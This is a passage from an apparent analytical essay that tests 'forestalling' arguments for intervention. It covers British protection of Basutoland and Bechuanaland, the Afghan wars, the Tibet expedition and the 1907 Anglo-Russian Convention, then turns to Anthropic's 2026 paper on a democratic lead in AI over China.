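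The Basotho then had to choose between direct British rule and complete independence. They had just fought a colonial army to a standstill and still had their guns. Some wanted independence, but the majority feared the Free State and chose to stay under the Crown, which took the country back in 1884. Their choice is better evidence than Moshoeshoe's appeal, because he had asked for help while losing a war and without knowing what British rule would be like. His successors knew, and they distinguished carefully between the Queen's government and the settlers'.

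They had reason to doubt the Queen's government as well. In 1876 the French missionary Eugène Casalis passed on a report that Britain might offer the Free State Basutoland and £100,000 to join a South African confederation. He hoped there was no real danger but thought it necessary to keep watch (*Eugene Casalis to Frederick Chesson, 23 June 1876*). Nothing came of it. Eldredge argues that for the next century, fear of the Boers limited how far the Basotho could resist the British. Because the Boers would have been worse rulers, Britain could govern badly and still be the better choice.

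### Bechuanaland and the road north

Boer freebooters, armed adventurers who fought in Tswana wars in return for land, had set up a small republic called Stellaland on territory taken from several chiefs. In 1884 Britain and the Transvaal agreed on a boundary, and Britain declared a protectorate over the Tswana country outside it. The freebooters kept attacking a chief whom Britain had promised to protect, so the danger was again easy to see. But British ministers had motives of their own. *British Protectorate*, in The Pamphlet Collection of Sir Robert Stout, notes that the protectorate preserved the Cape's trade route to the interior and the "sole channel for South African colonial expansion". After Germany annexed South West Africa, Bechuanaland also separated the Germans from the Transvaal, and Britain feared that the two might join up.

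A British force under Sir Charles Warren removed the freebooters in 1885 without a battle. While there, he asked the chiefs further north what powers they would give the Queen. The government's Law Officers quoted their answers the next year. Khama, the Christian king of the Bangwato, would let her make laws for black and white people alike. Sechele of the Bakwena wanted to rule his own people by custom and leave the white people to her. Gaseitsiwe of the Bangwaketse would rule his people under her authority, while she ruled the white people directly. In September 1885 Britain made the land south of the Molopo river a colony, British Bechuanaland, and kept the north, where these three ruled, as a protectorate.

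### Khama, Sebele and Bathoen in London

Britain wanted to spend as little as possible on the Bechuanaland protectorate, and Rhodes's company was willing to take it over. The company held a royal charter and already governed the Ndebele and Shona in what became Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe. In November 1894 Rosebery's government, which had just taken Uganda to keep others out, promised that Bechuanaland would join the company's territory within months. The British High Commissioner in South Africa, Henry Loch, protested that it would be "a breach of faith" to hand Khama to a company that depended on what it could get out of the country.

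Parsons (1997) recounts in *Khama and Jameson* how the chiefs fought this. Khama and 135 other Bangwato sent a petition, which a British official friendly to Rhodes delayed for a month. Khama then sailed for England with Sebele, Sechele's son, and Bathoen, Gaseitsiwe's son. Leander Starr Jameson, the company's administrator, tried to talk him out of it, and the High Commissioner and Rhodes also tried at Cape Town. The chiefs landed on 6 September 1895. When a reporter asked Khama whether Rhodes's verbal assurances satisfied him, he said that words were worth nothing unless someone put them on record.

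They asked the new Colonial Secretary, Joseph Chamberlain, to leave them under the Queen. They told him that the company would sell their land and fill the country with liquor shops, and that the Shona and Ndebele disliked its rule. While Chamberlain took a six-week holiday, the chiefs toured England, Scotland and Wales, speaking in chapels and at civic receptions. Mmegi, a Botswana newspaper, describes an audience of more than 500 at Wellingborough. In Birmingham, Chamberlain's political base, Khama told his hosts that they could not judge whether he or the company was telling the truth, but "we live near, and we know."

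The settlement of 6 November gave the three chiefs much of what they wanted. Each kept a reserve under the Crown, but they gave up a strip of land for a railway and all their rights outside the reserves except hunting. Most of the remaining protectorate was to go to the company. Parsons thinks Chamberlain had a political reason to be generous, as he wanted to win back Nonconformist voters he had alienated. Rhodes was furious and cabled that it was humiliating to be "utterly beaten".

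Rhodes wanted more than the protectorate's land. Earlier in 1895 he had written to an associate that the company needed the right to administer the protectorate so that it could gather forces at Gaberones, near the Transvaal border. On 29 December Jameson invaded the Transvaal with a few hundred mounted men, hoping to support a rising in Johannesburg, and surrendered within days. Part of his force set out from Pitsani, on the land of a lesser chief, Montsioa, whose district the company had taken over shortly before the settlement. In a despatch printed in The London Gazette in February 1896, Chamberlain explained that he had let the company recruit Bechuanaland police because its territory was growing. He denied knowing about the raid in advance. Parsons thinks Chamberlain was complicit in the preparations, though not very enthusiastic about them.

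After the raid, Britain dropped the transfer. The company never governed the protectorate, though government lawyers later advised the Colonial Office that it still had first call on land and mineral concessions there. In March 1896 the Ndebele rose against the company, and the Shona followed in June. Their grievances included company taxes, forced labour and seizures of land and cattle, which bore out what the chiefs had said about how the company's subjects saw it.

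They did not speak for everyone in Bechuanaland. In *On Display*, a review of Parsons's book about the journey, Jacobson points out that the Tswana treated the Sarwa, or Bushmen, and the Kgalagadi as little more than serfs. The lawyers' summary described some of the land outside the reserves as inhabited only by nomadic Bushmen, whom Chamberlain did not consult.

### A transfer that never happened

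Britain defeated both Boer republics in the South African War of 1899–1902, then let its former rivals join the Cape and Natal in the Union of South Africa, a self-governing British dominion under white rule. In 1908 Basotho chiefs petitioned King Edward VII to keep their country out of the Union, and they succeeded for the time being. But the South Africa Act of 1909 allowed the king to transfer the government of Basutoland, Bechuanaland and Swaziland to the Union if its parliament asked.

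Keir Hardie, a Labour member, proposed an amendment requiring the consent of the territories and a delay of at least ten years. Hansard (1909) shows that he withdrew it after a minister, Colonel Seely, promised that Parliament could debate any transfer and that the government would consider the inhabitants' wishes "most carefully". A schedule to the Act barred the sale of tribal land in Basutoland and the reserves. *Responsible government in the Dominions (Vol. 2)*, a legal work, called this protection "as complete as it can be made by law", but later events suggest otherwise. The same Act required a two-thirds majority to remove the voting rights of black men in the Cape, and the Union still removed African voters from the common roll in 1936 and those it classed as Coloured in 1956.

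South African governments repeatedly asked for the territories, and in 1938 Britain seemed almost ready to agree before the Second World War intervened. The National Party came to power in 1948 with its programme of apartheid, or enforced racial separation under white rule. Two years later, The Spectator (1950) still said it was accepted that the territories would join South Africa "sooner or later", but added that no British party could transfer them against their freely expressed will. Largely to avoid offending South Africa, the British government that year banished Seretse Khama, Khama's grandson and heir, who had married a white Englishwoman.

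In April 1954 Winston Churchill, then prime minister, refused to transfer the territories to South Africa "at the present time". Hansard (1954) records that when asked whether the duty to consult the inhabitants meant that they had to consent, he would not give an opinion. South Africa made its last request in 1956. Botswana and Lesotho became independent in the autumn of 1966, with Seretse Khama as Botswana's first president.

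The Tswana south of the Molopo show what transfer could have meant. Britain gave their colony to the Cape in 1895, so they became part of the Union and later lived under apartheid. In 1977 South Africa declared part of the area an independent "homeland", which no other country recognised, and stripped its people of South African citizenship. Under company rule, the protectorate would probably have become part of Rhodesia, where white settlers declared independence in 1965 to avoid majority rule. On either comparison, the people of the protectorate fared better under Britain. But nobody could have foreseen apartheid in 1868, and Britain was willing to consider handing over the territories for decades before it finally refused.

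British protection did not make the Basotho prosperous. They never recovered the grain land west of the Caledon. Immigrants crowded into what was left, and in the 1890s drought, locusts and a cattle plague brought famine. The British still doubled the hut tax in 1898. Eldredge dates Basutoland's permanent dependence on imported food to 1903, and with it the need for men to earn wages on Free State farms and in South African mines. Basutoland remained outside apartheid, but its migrant workers worked under apartheid laws for months at a time. Majeke, in *The Role of the Missionaries in Conquest*, denies that direct British rule was a victory, because it left the Basotho in stagnation and poverty. That is a fair description of the economy, but independence in 1884 would not have returned the lost land, and under Free State rule the Basotho might well have lost the rest.

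### What made the fear well founded

British ministers had no wish to exaggerate the threat, since they had abandoned the region in 1854 and wanted no new expense, but they could point to an invasion under way. In Bechuanaland, the freebooters were occupying land and attacking a chief. The fear of a link between Germany and the Transvaal was much more speculative, and by itself would have made the case for protection more like Rosebery's case for Uganda.

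In Basutoland and Bechuanaland, the claim that another power would rule worse came from the people who would be ruled. They had evidence from across their borders and changed their views as they learned more. The Basotho asked for British rule in 1868, fought the Cape in 1880 and chose the Crown again in 1884. Their leaders, Khama and Letsie, also hoped to keep their own authority. But they were risking their own land on the comparison, while McIlwraith in Queensland was risking other people's.

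Limited rule kept U low. After 1884 Britain governed Basutoland through its chiefs, with few officials, and gave no land to white settlers. Where the protector wanted the land itself, as the Cape did in Quthing, U rose towards R and the case for protection failed. Britain's thrift made annexation safer by limiting officials' interference in people's lives, but it also left little money for schools and farming. Limited rule also depended on who held power, and Britain gave the Basotho to the Cape three years after they had accepted the Queen's government.

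## Afghanistan and Tibet, 1838–1907: keeping Russia away from India

In 1838 more than 1,500 miles separated British India from the nearest Russian troops. Over the next 66 years Britain invaded Afghanistan twice and Tibet once to stop Russia from coming closer. Afghanistan and Tibet mattered to Britain mainly because of India, much as Uganda mattered mainly because of Suez.

Few British officials expected a Russian army to march into India. *The Legend of the Great Game* (Yapp, 2001) describes a debate between a "forward" school, which wanted outposts and buffer states beyond the frontier, and a "backward" school, which wanted to stay behind it. Both thought the main danger lay inside India. A small British garrison held down a vast population, and if the Russians came near, discontented princes and soldiers might conclude that British rule was ending. Britain would then need so many extra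 troops that India would no longer be worth holding.

*Twin Imperial Disasters*, by the historian Alexander Morrison (2014), quotes Lord Auckland, governor-general of India during the first Afghan war, on the Russian threat in 1840. Auckland had "no great fear that the Cossack and the Sepoy will shortly meet" (sepoys were Indian soldiers in British service), but he worried that Russia would give the region's malcontents a second power to rally to. On this view, Russia could do harm without invading, and even an envoy or a rumour counted as an advance. The worry was reasonable, but almost no evidence could show that the danger had passed.

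### Herat and Kabul, 1838

Russia had beaten Persia in two wars, the second ending in 1828, and had become the strongest foreign influence at the Persian court. In November 1837 Muhammad Shah of Persia besieged Herat, an independent Afghan city on the road to India. Count Simonich, the Russian envoy, joined him in camp. The British saw the siege as a Russian advance by proxy.

Morrison concludes from Simonich's letters that the shah planned the attack on Herat himself and that Simonich at first thought it would fail. He changed his mind once he saw how much the British disliked the idea. In April 1836 he wrote that he wanted the shah to succeed "precisely because the English are opposing them with all their means". Historians still disagree about whether St Petersburg had authorised him to encourage the siege. Either way, British alarm had made Herat more interesting to the Russians.

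A second scare came from Kabul. Its ruler, Dost Muhammad, wanted to recover Peshawar from Ranjit Singh, the Sikh ruler of the Punjab and Britain's main ally in the region. A British envoy, Captain Alexander Burnes, reached Kabul in the autumn of 1837 and let him hope to get it, although Auckland had no intention of putting pressure on Ranjit Singh. In December a Russian envoy, Ivan Vitkevich, also arrived. He was a Pole whom the Russians had exiled to the steppe at 14 for belonging to a secret society, and he had become an officer there. Burnes, who invited Vitkevich to dinner, told his brother-in-law that the tsar was offering Dost Muhammad money to fight Ranjit Singh.

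Vitkevich's written instructions were to urge the rulers of Kabul and Kandahar to unite against the British, without promising them direct help. He seems to have gone further and offered money. Morrison calls the Russian aim almost a mirror image of the British one, since each power wanted Afghanistan as a barrier against the other. Vitkevich's patron, General Perovsky, the governor of Orenburg on the steppe frontier, had made the forestalling argument in 1836, with Britain as the worse power. He warned that if a British client took Afghanistan, the English would be "just a step away from Bukhara itself", and all Central Asia would be in their hands.

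In January 1838 Auckland claimed to attach little importance to Vitkevich. By the summer he had decided to depose Dost Muhammad and restore Shah Shuja, a former king living in exile under British protection. Burnes had talked up the Russian danger, partly to make his own mission look more important. On 1 October Auckland published his reasons in the Simla Manifesto, which did not mention Russia. In it he accused Dost Muhammad of attacking Ranjit Singh without provocation and of supporting Persian designs, and promised that British troops would leave once Shuja was secure.

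By then the shah had gone home. He had failed to take Herat by assault in June, and a British officer, Eldred Pottinger, had helped the defenders. Britain had meanwhile landed a small force on Kharg, a Persian island in the Gulf, and threatened war. The shah lifted the siege on 9 September. Vitkevich had left Kabul months earlier, and the Russian government was replacing Simonich. Auckland knew the siege was over but still sent his army in December. He explained in March 1839 that Britain had "to raise up a permanent barrier against schemes of aggression". The Russian foreign minister, Count Nesselrode, tried to avert the invasion by improving relations with Britain, but he failed.

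Two of the facts behind the invasion had changed but the conclusion had not, which is a strong sign that the argument was self-serving. Auckland could have replied that the Persians might return, and in 1856 they did, taking Herat. Britain again sent troops to the Gulf, the milder step that had worked in 1838 before the invasion began, and forced the Persians out within months without invading Afghanistan.

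### The retreat from Kabul

The British took Kabul in August 1839 and put Shuja on the throne, but he had little support and depended on their troops. In November 1841 the city rose and a crowd killed Burnes. In January 1842 about 4,500 soldiers and 12,000 camp followers, most of them Indian, set out for Jalalabad, about 90 miles away through the winter passes. Afghan attacks and the cold destroyed the column within a week. Only a small number escaped or lived through captivity. Dr William Brydon was not the sole survivor, as Yapp points out, though a popular story says he was. *Beyond the Khyber Pass*, a popular history, gives a British estimate of about 15,000 casualties for 1842, but nobody counted the Afghan dead. A second British army marched to Kabul that autumn, blew up the great bazaar and left.

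Afghans had murdered Shuja by then, and Dost Muhammad, whom Auckland had removed as a danger to India, took back his throne. He signed two treaties of friendship with Britain in the 1850s, and he did not attack India in 1857, when a large part of the Indian army rebelled and Peshawar was weakly held.

Russia had its own disaster at the same time. In November 1839 Perovsky marched on Khiva, south of the Aral Sea, and the winter forced him back with heavy losses. He had urged the expedition for years, mainly because Khiva held Russians as slaves, so the British had not caused it. But each government treated rumours of the other's expedition as a further reason for its own.

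### Why Russia kept advancing

Late in 1864 Prince Gorchakov, the Russian foreign minister, sent a circular to Russia's embassies explaining why its troops were moving south through Central Asia. He argued that a civilised state with raiders on its border has to subdue them for security and trade, and then has to protect its new subjects from other raiders further on. He wrote that the Americans, the French in Algeria and the British in India had all done the same. Morrison quotes Gorchakov's best-known remark in *Beyond the ‘Great Game’*, that "the greatest difficulty consists in knowing how to stop". Gorchakov said that Russia had now reached a line where it could stop.

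Russian troops took Tashkent the following June, and Samarkand in 1868. Russia made Khiva a protectorate in 1873 and annexed the khanate of Khoqand in 1876. The whole conquest added 1.5 million square miles and at least six million people to the empire, according to AISSECO, an Italian association of historians of eastern Europe, in its notice of Morrison's book on the subject.

Historians disagree about how much Russia's conquest of Central Asia had to do with Britain. Soviet writers attributed it to Moscow's textile manufacturers, who wanted cotton after the American Civil War cut off their supply. Morrison (2014), in *Killing the 'Cotton Canard' and getting rid of the 'Great Game'*, objects that the conquest began in earnest in 1853, eight years before that war. He also doubts that disobedient generals dragged the government along, because a steppe campaign needed thousands of camels and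 months of preparation, and the tsar personally approved each stage up to the fall of Tashkent. He finds it remarkable how seldom India came into the planning. In his view, Russia's rulers nearly always chose to advance for the sake of prestige, because they thought a great power could not back down before weaker Asian states.

Dietrich Geyer, a German historian, had given more weight to competition with Britain and to Russia's wish to recover the standing it had lost in the Crimean War. The two explanations overlap, because Russians measured their prestige against Britain's. Russian officials also used the rivalry in arguments with one another. In 1863 the war minister, Dmitry Miliutin, cited the possibility of threatening India to persuade the more cautious Gorchakov to join two lines of forts.

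If Morrison is right, Russia would have conquered most of Central Asia whatever Britain did. British alarmists were right that the Russians would keep advancing and that their promises to stop were unreliable, but wrong about where the Russians were trying to go.

### The expedition to India, 1878

An obelisk near Jam, in what is now Uzbekistan, stands over the graves of soldiers who, according to its inscription, "were ordered on the expedition to India in 1878". The expedition was real, and Russia ordered it in response to Britain.

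Russia had just defeated the Ottoman Empire, and the peace treaty of March 1878 created a large Bulgaria under Russian influence. Britain sent warships towards Constantinople, brought Indian troops to Malta and threatened war unless Russia revised the treaty. Russia could not match the British navy, so its generals looked for somewhere to hurt Britain by land. On 2 April General von Kaufman, the governor-general of Turkestan, proposed moving troops towards the Afghan frontier.

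The Russian mission to Kabul was certainly a response to British pressure over Turkey as a whole. Yapp's *British Perceptions of the Russian Threat to India* (1987) calls the Malta operation its direct cause, but the dates do not quite fit. Kaufman made his proposal two weeks before London announced that the Indian troops were coming, and Miliutin's committee took it up on 16 April, the day before the announcement.

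Morrison has followed the plan through the Russian archives. The committee met to consider a march on India through Persia and Herat, which Miliutin privately called a "fantastical project". The governor of Orenburg said that an attack on India would need at least 150,000 men, and that nobody could supply them. Miliutin preferred something cheaper that would make the British fear for their hold on India. He backed Kaufman's plan and, as an afterthought, suggested the mission to Kabul that started a war. Its purpose was to reassure the amir of Afghanistan, Shir Ali, that the troops meant him no harm.

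By mid-July Kaufman had 12,356 men at Jam and nearby, but they went no further. On 13 July the powers signed a new treaty in Berlin that made Bulgaria smaller, and at the end of the month the tsar called off the march. Peter Hopkirk's popular history describes a force of 30,000 on its way to invade India. The Russian historian Evgeny Sergeev also thinks the plan was serious, but describes it as an invasion of northern Afghanistan that would destabilise India. Tatiana Zagorodnikova, who edited the Russian documents, thinks it was a demonstration from the start. The committee's discussion supports her view, though ordering 12,000 men to march towards a frontier was more than a bluff. If Britain and Russia had gone to war that summer, some of these troops would probably have entered Afghanistan.

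### Stoletov, Lytton and Lord Salisbury's maps

Major General Stoletov rode into Kabul on 10 August, four weeks after the Treaty of Berlin had settled the dispute that prompted his mission. He told Kaufman that the amir, Shir Ali, was delighted to see him. But in June a British informant in Kabul had reported that Shir Ali had told the Russians in writing that he could not receive an envoy. The informant said "the Amir is now at a loss what to do", because he feared losing his kingdom whichever side he chose.

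Lord Lytton, the viceroy of India, had wanted since 1876 to establish a permanent British mission in Kabul, by force if necessary, but Shir Ali had refused. Lytton did not expect an invasion either, and had written that "a wild Russian invasion of India is not the danger we foresee". He thought Afghanistan would fall under the influence of whichever power was advancing, and that India would then become restless.

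Lord Salisbury had made fun of such worries as Secretary of State for India. In June 1877 he told the House of Lords that people took fright because their maps were too small in scale, so that they could put a thumb on India and a finger on Russia. On a larger map, he said, they would need a ruler. Lytton alluded to this on 3 August 1878, when he wrote to Salisbury's successor that the Russians were now within 150 miles of the frontier, a distance that looked very small "even on the large scale maps".

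In the same letter Lytton wrote that Russia's injudicious action "fortunately affords us a convenient opportunity" to send a mission to Kabul. Nine days later he dismissed the reported Russian troop movements as intended "for frightening, rather than for fighting, purposes". He was right about the troops, and his case for a mission did not depend on them. Salisbury, now Foreign Secretary, was calmer but came to a similar position. He told the Russian chargé d'affaires in London that the troop movements had been "altogether natural", but that Britain could not accept a Russian envoy in Kabul if the amir refused a British one. His argument was now about equal status with Russia rather than safety.

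On 21 September Afghan guards turned back a British mission in the Khyber Pass. Britain sent an ultimatum in early November and invaded on the 21st. Stoletov had left Kabul by the end of August, though some of his staff remained. The Russian archives show that the Russian government had already ruled out military help for the amir, even in secret, and was keeping the remaining staff in Kabul so that it could offer their withdrawal as a concession. The British could probably have got the Russians out of Kabul by negotiation, but that would not have given Lytton his own resident there.

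The Russians had misjudged Britain just as badly. One of their generals, Geins, had advised that the British position in India was "hopeless", basing this largely on what British officers had published about their own fears. He and Kaufman concluded that Britain would not dare to invade Afghanistan for fear of a rising in India. In fact the same fear made Lytton more aggressive, and no rising took place. British writers who warned how fragile India was had helped to persuade the Russians that threatening it would be worthwhile.

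### What the second Afghan war achieved

Shir Ali fled north to ask for the tsar's help. Gorchakov replied that a visit would be useless, and when news came by telegram that the amir was too ill to travel, someone in St Petersburg wrote "so much the better" on it. Shir Ali died in northern Afghanistan early in 1879. His son Yaqub accepted a British resident, Sir Louis Cavagnari, but Afghan soldiers and townspeople killed Cavagnari and his escort that September, and the war resumed. An Afghan army killed nearly a thousand British and Indian soldiers at Maiwand in July 1880. General Roberts, who had occupied Kabul, advised leaving the country because "the less the Afghans see of us the less they will dislike us".

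The British needed someone to hand the country to before they could leave. They chose Abd al-Rahman, Shir Ali's nephew, who had lived in Russian territory for ten years on a Russian pension. They assumed that Russia had sent him, but Morrison finds that he planned his own return and that the Russians merely let him go. He turned out to be nobody's puppet, and in 1883 he told a visitor in Russian service that the Russians were his people's enemies, because there would have been no war if Shir Ali had not believed Stoletov.

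Britain took charge of Abd al-Rahman's foreign relations, paid him a subsidy and promised to help him against unprovoked attack if he followed its advice. Its agent in Kabul was an Indian Muslim, not a British officer. In 1873 Shir Ali had asked for a firm promise of protection against Russia, and the British government had declined because it did not share his alarm. After two years of war, it gave much the same promise to Abd al-Rahman, Shir Ali's nephew. The last-resort premise fails here about as clearly as anywhere in the imperial record.

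The war also brought the Russians closer. Their failure to help Shir Ali had humiliated them, and in early 1879 two senior officers, one of them the future war minister Kuropatkin, urged an advance through the Turkmen desert to Merv, north-west of Afghanistan, to restore Russian prestige. The general staff drew up a plan within days. Russia had considered campaigns against the Turkmen before 1878, but Morrison regards the wish to wipe out the humiliation as the deciding argument. In January 1881 Russian troops stormed the Turkmen fortress of Geok Tepe and killed thousands of people, many of them as they fled. In 1884 Russia annexed Merv, after years of assuring Britain that it would not.

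On 30 March 1885 Russian troops attacked an Afghan force at Panjdeh, an oasis south of Merv that both sides claimed, and killed several hundred men. Britain called up its reserves, and Parliament voted £11 million, most of it for a possible war with Russia. Abd al-Rahman, the Afghan emir, was visiting the viceroy in India at the time. He made little of the loss because he did not want the two empires to fight in his country. A joint commission then marked out the border. Russia kept Panjdeh, the Afghans kept a pass further west that mattered more to them, and Russia took no more land along that stretch of the border.

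### How real was the danger to India?

Yapp holds that all the evidence from Russia shows it had no plan to invade India. The expeditions its officers discussed were meant to stir up unrest, tie down British troops and make Britain more pliable in Europe. He thinks Russia threatened Britain in Central Asia out of weakness, because it was short of money and could not spare soldiers from its western border. British intelligence missed this almost completely.

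There is also evidence that Russia threatened India, and a viceroy would have been negligent to ignore it. In 1801 Tsar Paul I sent 20,000 Cossacks towards India, though they turned back while still inside Russia. Weller (2014), reviewing Sergeev's *The Great Game, 1856–1907*, reports that Sergeev found real war plans against British India, which the Russians had prepared over decades and gave up only in the mid-1880s. Russia's promises about Khiva and Merv had also been false.

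Yapp and Sergeev are partly arguing about different things. General staffs write plans for wars that their governments do not intend to start, and in 1878 the Russian government judged one such plan impossible. Russia was therefore extremely unlikely to invade India in any given year, but it was likely to make trouble on the frontier during a European crisis. Invading Afghanistan did nothing to prevent such trouble, used up troops that Britain would need, and made enemies of the Afghans, who were the main obstacle on the road to India.

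For the Afghans, the earlier inequality weighs against British intervention. Russian conquest could be terrible, as the Turkmen knew, so R was high. But p, the chance that Russia would take Afghanistan if Britain held back, was low, and U was the harm of a war. The British also could not hold the country long enough to provide the mild rule that might have justified the risk.

Soviet historians concluded that the British had simply invented the threat to hide their own expansion. That goes too far, because officials wrote about it in private as well. Many of them did gain from it, however. In 1884 Sir Charles MacGregor, an Indian Army general, calculated in a confidential study how many British troops India would need as the Russians came closer:

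| Position of Russia | British troops needed in India |
|---|---|
| As in 1884 | 55,000 |
| In control of Herat | 70,000 |
| In control of Kabul and Kandahar | 100,000 |
| Influence up to India's frontier | 125,000 |

The Indian government's requests for troops grew with each review, until it was asking for nearly 150,000 reinforcements in the first year of a war. Between 1903 and 1905 the Committee of Imperial Defence, Britain's main forum for strategy, spent half its meetings on India. Yapp suspects that the Indian government was not entirely honest, since the figures were often guesswork and it offered to pay for only 5,200 of the men. Lord Kitchener, the commander-in-chief in India, used the Russian danger in his campaigns to reorganise the army and to remove a rival from the viceroy's council. Yapp thinks the debate lasted so long because it suited so many people.

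### Younghusband in Tibet, 1903–1904

Lord Curzon, who became viceroy in 1899, belonged to the forward school. He had complaints about Tibet unrelated to Russia. The Tibetans ignored agreements on trade and the border that Britain had made with China, their nominal overlord, and the Dalai Lama returned Curzon's letters unopened.

Agvan Dorjiev alarmed Curzon more. He was a Buddhist monk from Siberia, and so a Russian subject, who had been one of the Dalai Lama's teachers. Dorjiev met Tsar Nicholas II in 1900 and again in 1901. Rumours followed that China had secretly signed Tibet over to Russia, and that Russian rifles were arriving in Lhasa. The rumours had some basis. Weller counts three Tibetan embassies to St Petersburg in Sergeev's account, and reports that Russia used Buddhist pilgrims as spies and hoped for an alliance with Tibet against Britain. Tibetans had good reason to want a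 second great power on their side, because the British were already on their border.

In April 1903 the Russian ambassador in London formally denied that Russia had a treaty about Tibet or agents there, but said it would not be indifferent if Britain upset the existing order. The cabinet was inclined to believe him, and in November it approved only a limited advance, to obtain satisfaction from the Tibetans and then withdraw. Early in 1904 Curzon reminded Colonel Francis Younghusband, who led the mission, that as far as the government was concerned they were advancing because the Tibetans had broken a convention, crossed the frontier and ignored British messages, not because of Dorjiev or Russian rifles. Curzon had to leave out the foreign threat, although it was what worried him most, whereas McIlwraith in Queensland had used one to win London over to something he also wanted for other reasons.

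On 31 March 1904, near the village of Guru, about 1,500 Tibetans with swords and old muskets blocked the road from behind a stone wall. British officers ordered their Indian troops to disarm them, a scuffle broke out and a Tibetan general fired a pistol. The troops opened fire at close range with rifles, machine guns and artillery. Within minutes they killed between 600 and 700 Tibetans, many of whom were walking away. About a dozen people on the British side were wounded, and none died. The officer in charge of the machine guns wrote home that the slaughter had sickened him and that he had stopped firing.

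Two weeks later ministers asked the House of Commons to let them charge the expedition to Indian taxpayers. By law they needed its permission to do this for a campaign beyond India's borders. Opposition members questioned the war and its cost to India, but the government had a large majority and won the vote.

Younghusband entered Lhasa on 3 August. He found no Russian agents, garrison or arsenal, only a handful of Russian-made rifles of the kind that traders carried all over Asia. The Dalai Lama had fled to Mongolia with Dorjiev. Russia had been at war with Japan since February and could not have sent help even if it had wanted to. Younghusband made the remaining Tibetan leaders sign a treaty that excluded other foreign powers, imposed an indemnity of about £500,000 and let Britain occupy a border valley until they had paid it, which would take 75 years. The British government thought he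 had gone too far, and cut the indemnity by two-thirds and the occupation to three years.

China gained most from the expedition. It paid the indemnity on Tibet's behalf to assert its sovereignty, and began to govern actively a country it had largely left alone. In 1910 Chinese troops marched into Lhasa, and the Dalai Lama fled again, this time to British India. Curzon had worried about Russia, but China was the rival that moved in, and he had made this easier by breaking Tibet's small army and driving out its ruler.

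### The Anglo-Russian Convention of 1907

On 31 August 1907 Britain and Russia signed three agreements in St Petersburg, usually called the Anglo-Russian Convention. Russia accepted that Afghanistan was outside its sphere of influence and agreed to deal with the amir only through Britain. Britain promised not to annex the country or interfere in its government. Both powers recognised Chinese authority over Tibet and agreed not to send representatives to Lhasa. They divided Persia into a large Russian sphere in the north, which included the capital, a smaller British one in the south-east next to India, and a neutral zone between them.

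So a treaty did what three invasions had not, though it is harder to say whether it could have come sooner. History Today's *Two Forgotten Missions in Central Asia* says that Britain and Russia had earlier chances to agree on spheres of influence but missed them because of mutual suspicion. It quotes Lord Palmerston, who as Foreign Secretary in 1835 described the two countries as "snarling at each other, hating each other but neither wishing for war". Yapp sees slow and unsteady progress towards a settlement from 1867 onwards. In 1873 Russia agreed that Afghanistan lay outside its influence, and the commissions of the 1880s and 1890s fixed the Afghan border.

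Stoletov did go to Kabul five years after the agreement of 1873, as a member of the forward school would answer, and his mission shows that a promise about Afghanistan was unlikely to survive if the two powers were close to war elsewhere. By 1907 the wider quarrel had eased, because Russia had lost a war to Japan and gone through a revolution, and both governments had begun to fear Germany more than each other. Auckland and Lytton could not have obtained the terms of 1907, but they did not need them, because the Persians had left Herat before the first invasion and the Russians were ready to bargain over Kabul before the second.

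The two empires settled their differences in the Convention without consulting the countries concerned. Abd al-Rahman's son Habibullah, now amir, refused to consent to the part about Afghanistan, and the powers declared it in force anyway. Persia suffered most. A revolution there had produced an elected parliament less than a year before the Convention, and many of the revolution's supporters had counted on British sympathy. In 1908 the shah's Cossack Brigade, led by Russian officers, shelled the parliament building. When a restored parliament hired an American in 1911 to put the country's finances in order, Russia sent troops and demanded his dismissal. Britain, which now needed Russia against Germany, did not stand in the way.

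## The case for a democratic lead in AI over China

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, is the fullest statement of the forestalling argument about AI by a leading company. It focuses on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which Anthropic considers the regime most able to use frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) to entrench authoritarian rule.

### Anthropic's two scenarios

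Anthropic expects AI to amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" by 2028, and it describes two ways the world might look by then.

In one scenario, American models in 2028 are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the gap is growing. Every leading lab is in the United States. Democracies use the time to secure their computer networks and write the rules for AI, and they have more leverage when they bargain with Beijing. In the other scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts them in its economy and army faster than the United States does, and sells cheap data centres and adequate models to much of the world.

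The bad scenario is milder than the usual argument suggests. Anthropic warns in its introduction that Chinese firms might overtake America, but in the scenario they are still slightly behind. That is close to Anthropic's own assessment in May 2026, which put the American lead at several months or more. Queensland feared that Germany would own New Guinea instead of Britain, whereas Anthropic mainly fears that China will have nearly the same AI at nearly the same time. Anthropic therefore needs an argument for widening the lead, not just for continuing to build.

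Anthropic's most interesting argument is that powerful AI could make repression easier. Authoritarian governments have always been limited by their need for large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, and AI could do much of that work. Anthropic also expects AI to change the military balance quickly, because a government could put a new model into service within weeks. Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected partners in April 2026, which can find software flaws and combine them into an attack without human help. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the CCP could have used it to break further into American infrastructure.

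Anthropic also argues that in a close race, companies would release models sooner and test them less, and governments would hesitate to regulate. A long lead would relieve the pressure from China but not the pressure that American companies put on one another, which could be just as strong if all the leading labs were American.

To get this lead, Anthropic relies mainly on export controls, the legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Labs need advanced chips to train and run models, and Anthropic thinks a lack of computing power is what holds Chinese labs back. It wants the government to stop chip smuggling and to stop Chinese firms from using controlled chips in other countries' data centres. American law still allowed this overseas use in May. The House of Representatives had voted 369–22 in January to close that gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill.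 Anthropic also wants action against distillation, in which a lab trains its model on the answers of another developer's model, and it wants other countries to adopt American AI before they adopt China's.

In the paper, Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts but says they are most likely to succeed while the United States has a large advantage. It therefore treats an agreement as something to seek after the United States gains the lead, whereas the last-resort premise requires that no agreement would be an adequate substitute for that lead.

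Anthropic calls the competition an "ongoing contest for advantage" and rejects the idea of a race with a finish line, after which one side has won for good. Yet much of its paper assumes something close to a finish line. Anthropic calls 2026 the "breakaway opportunity" for American AI, hopes to "lock in" the lead, and argues that an advantage in compute compounds into better algorithms and then into a durable lead. If leads do compound, whoever is ahead in 2028 may stay ahead, which is a good reason to hurry. A few months' delay for safety would matter much less in an open-ended contest.

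### Earlier versions, 2024–2025

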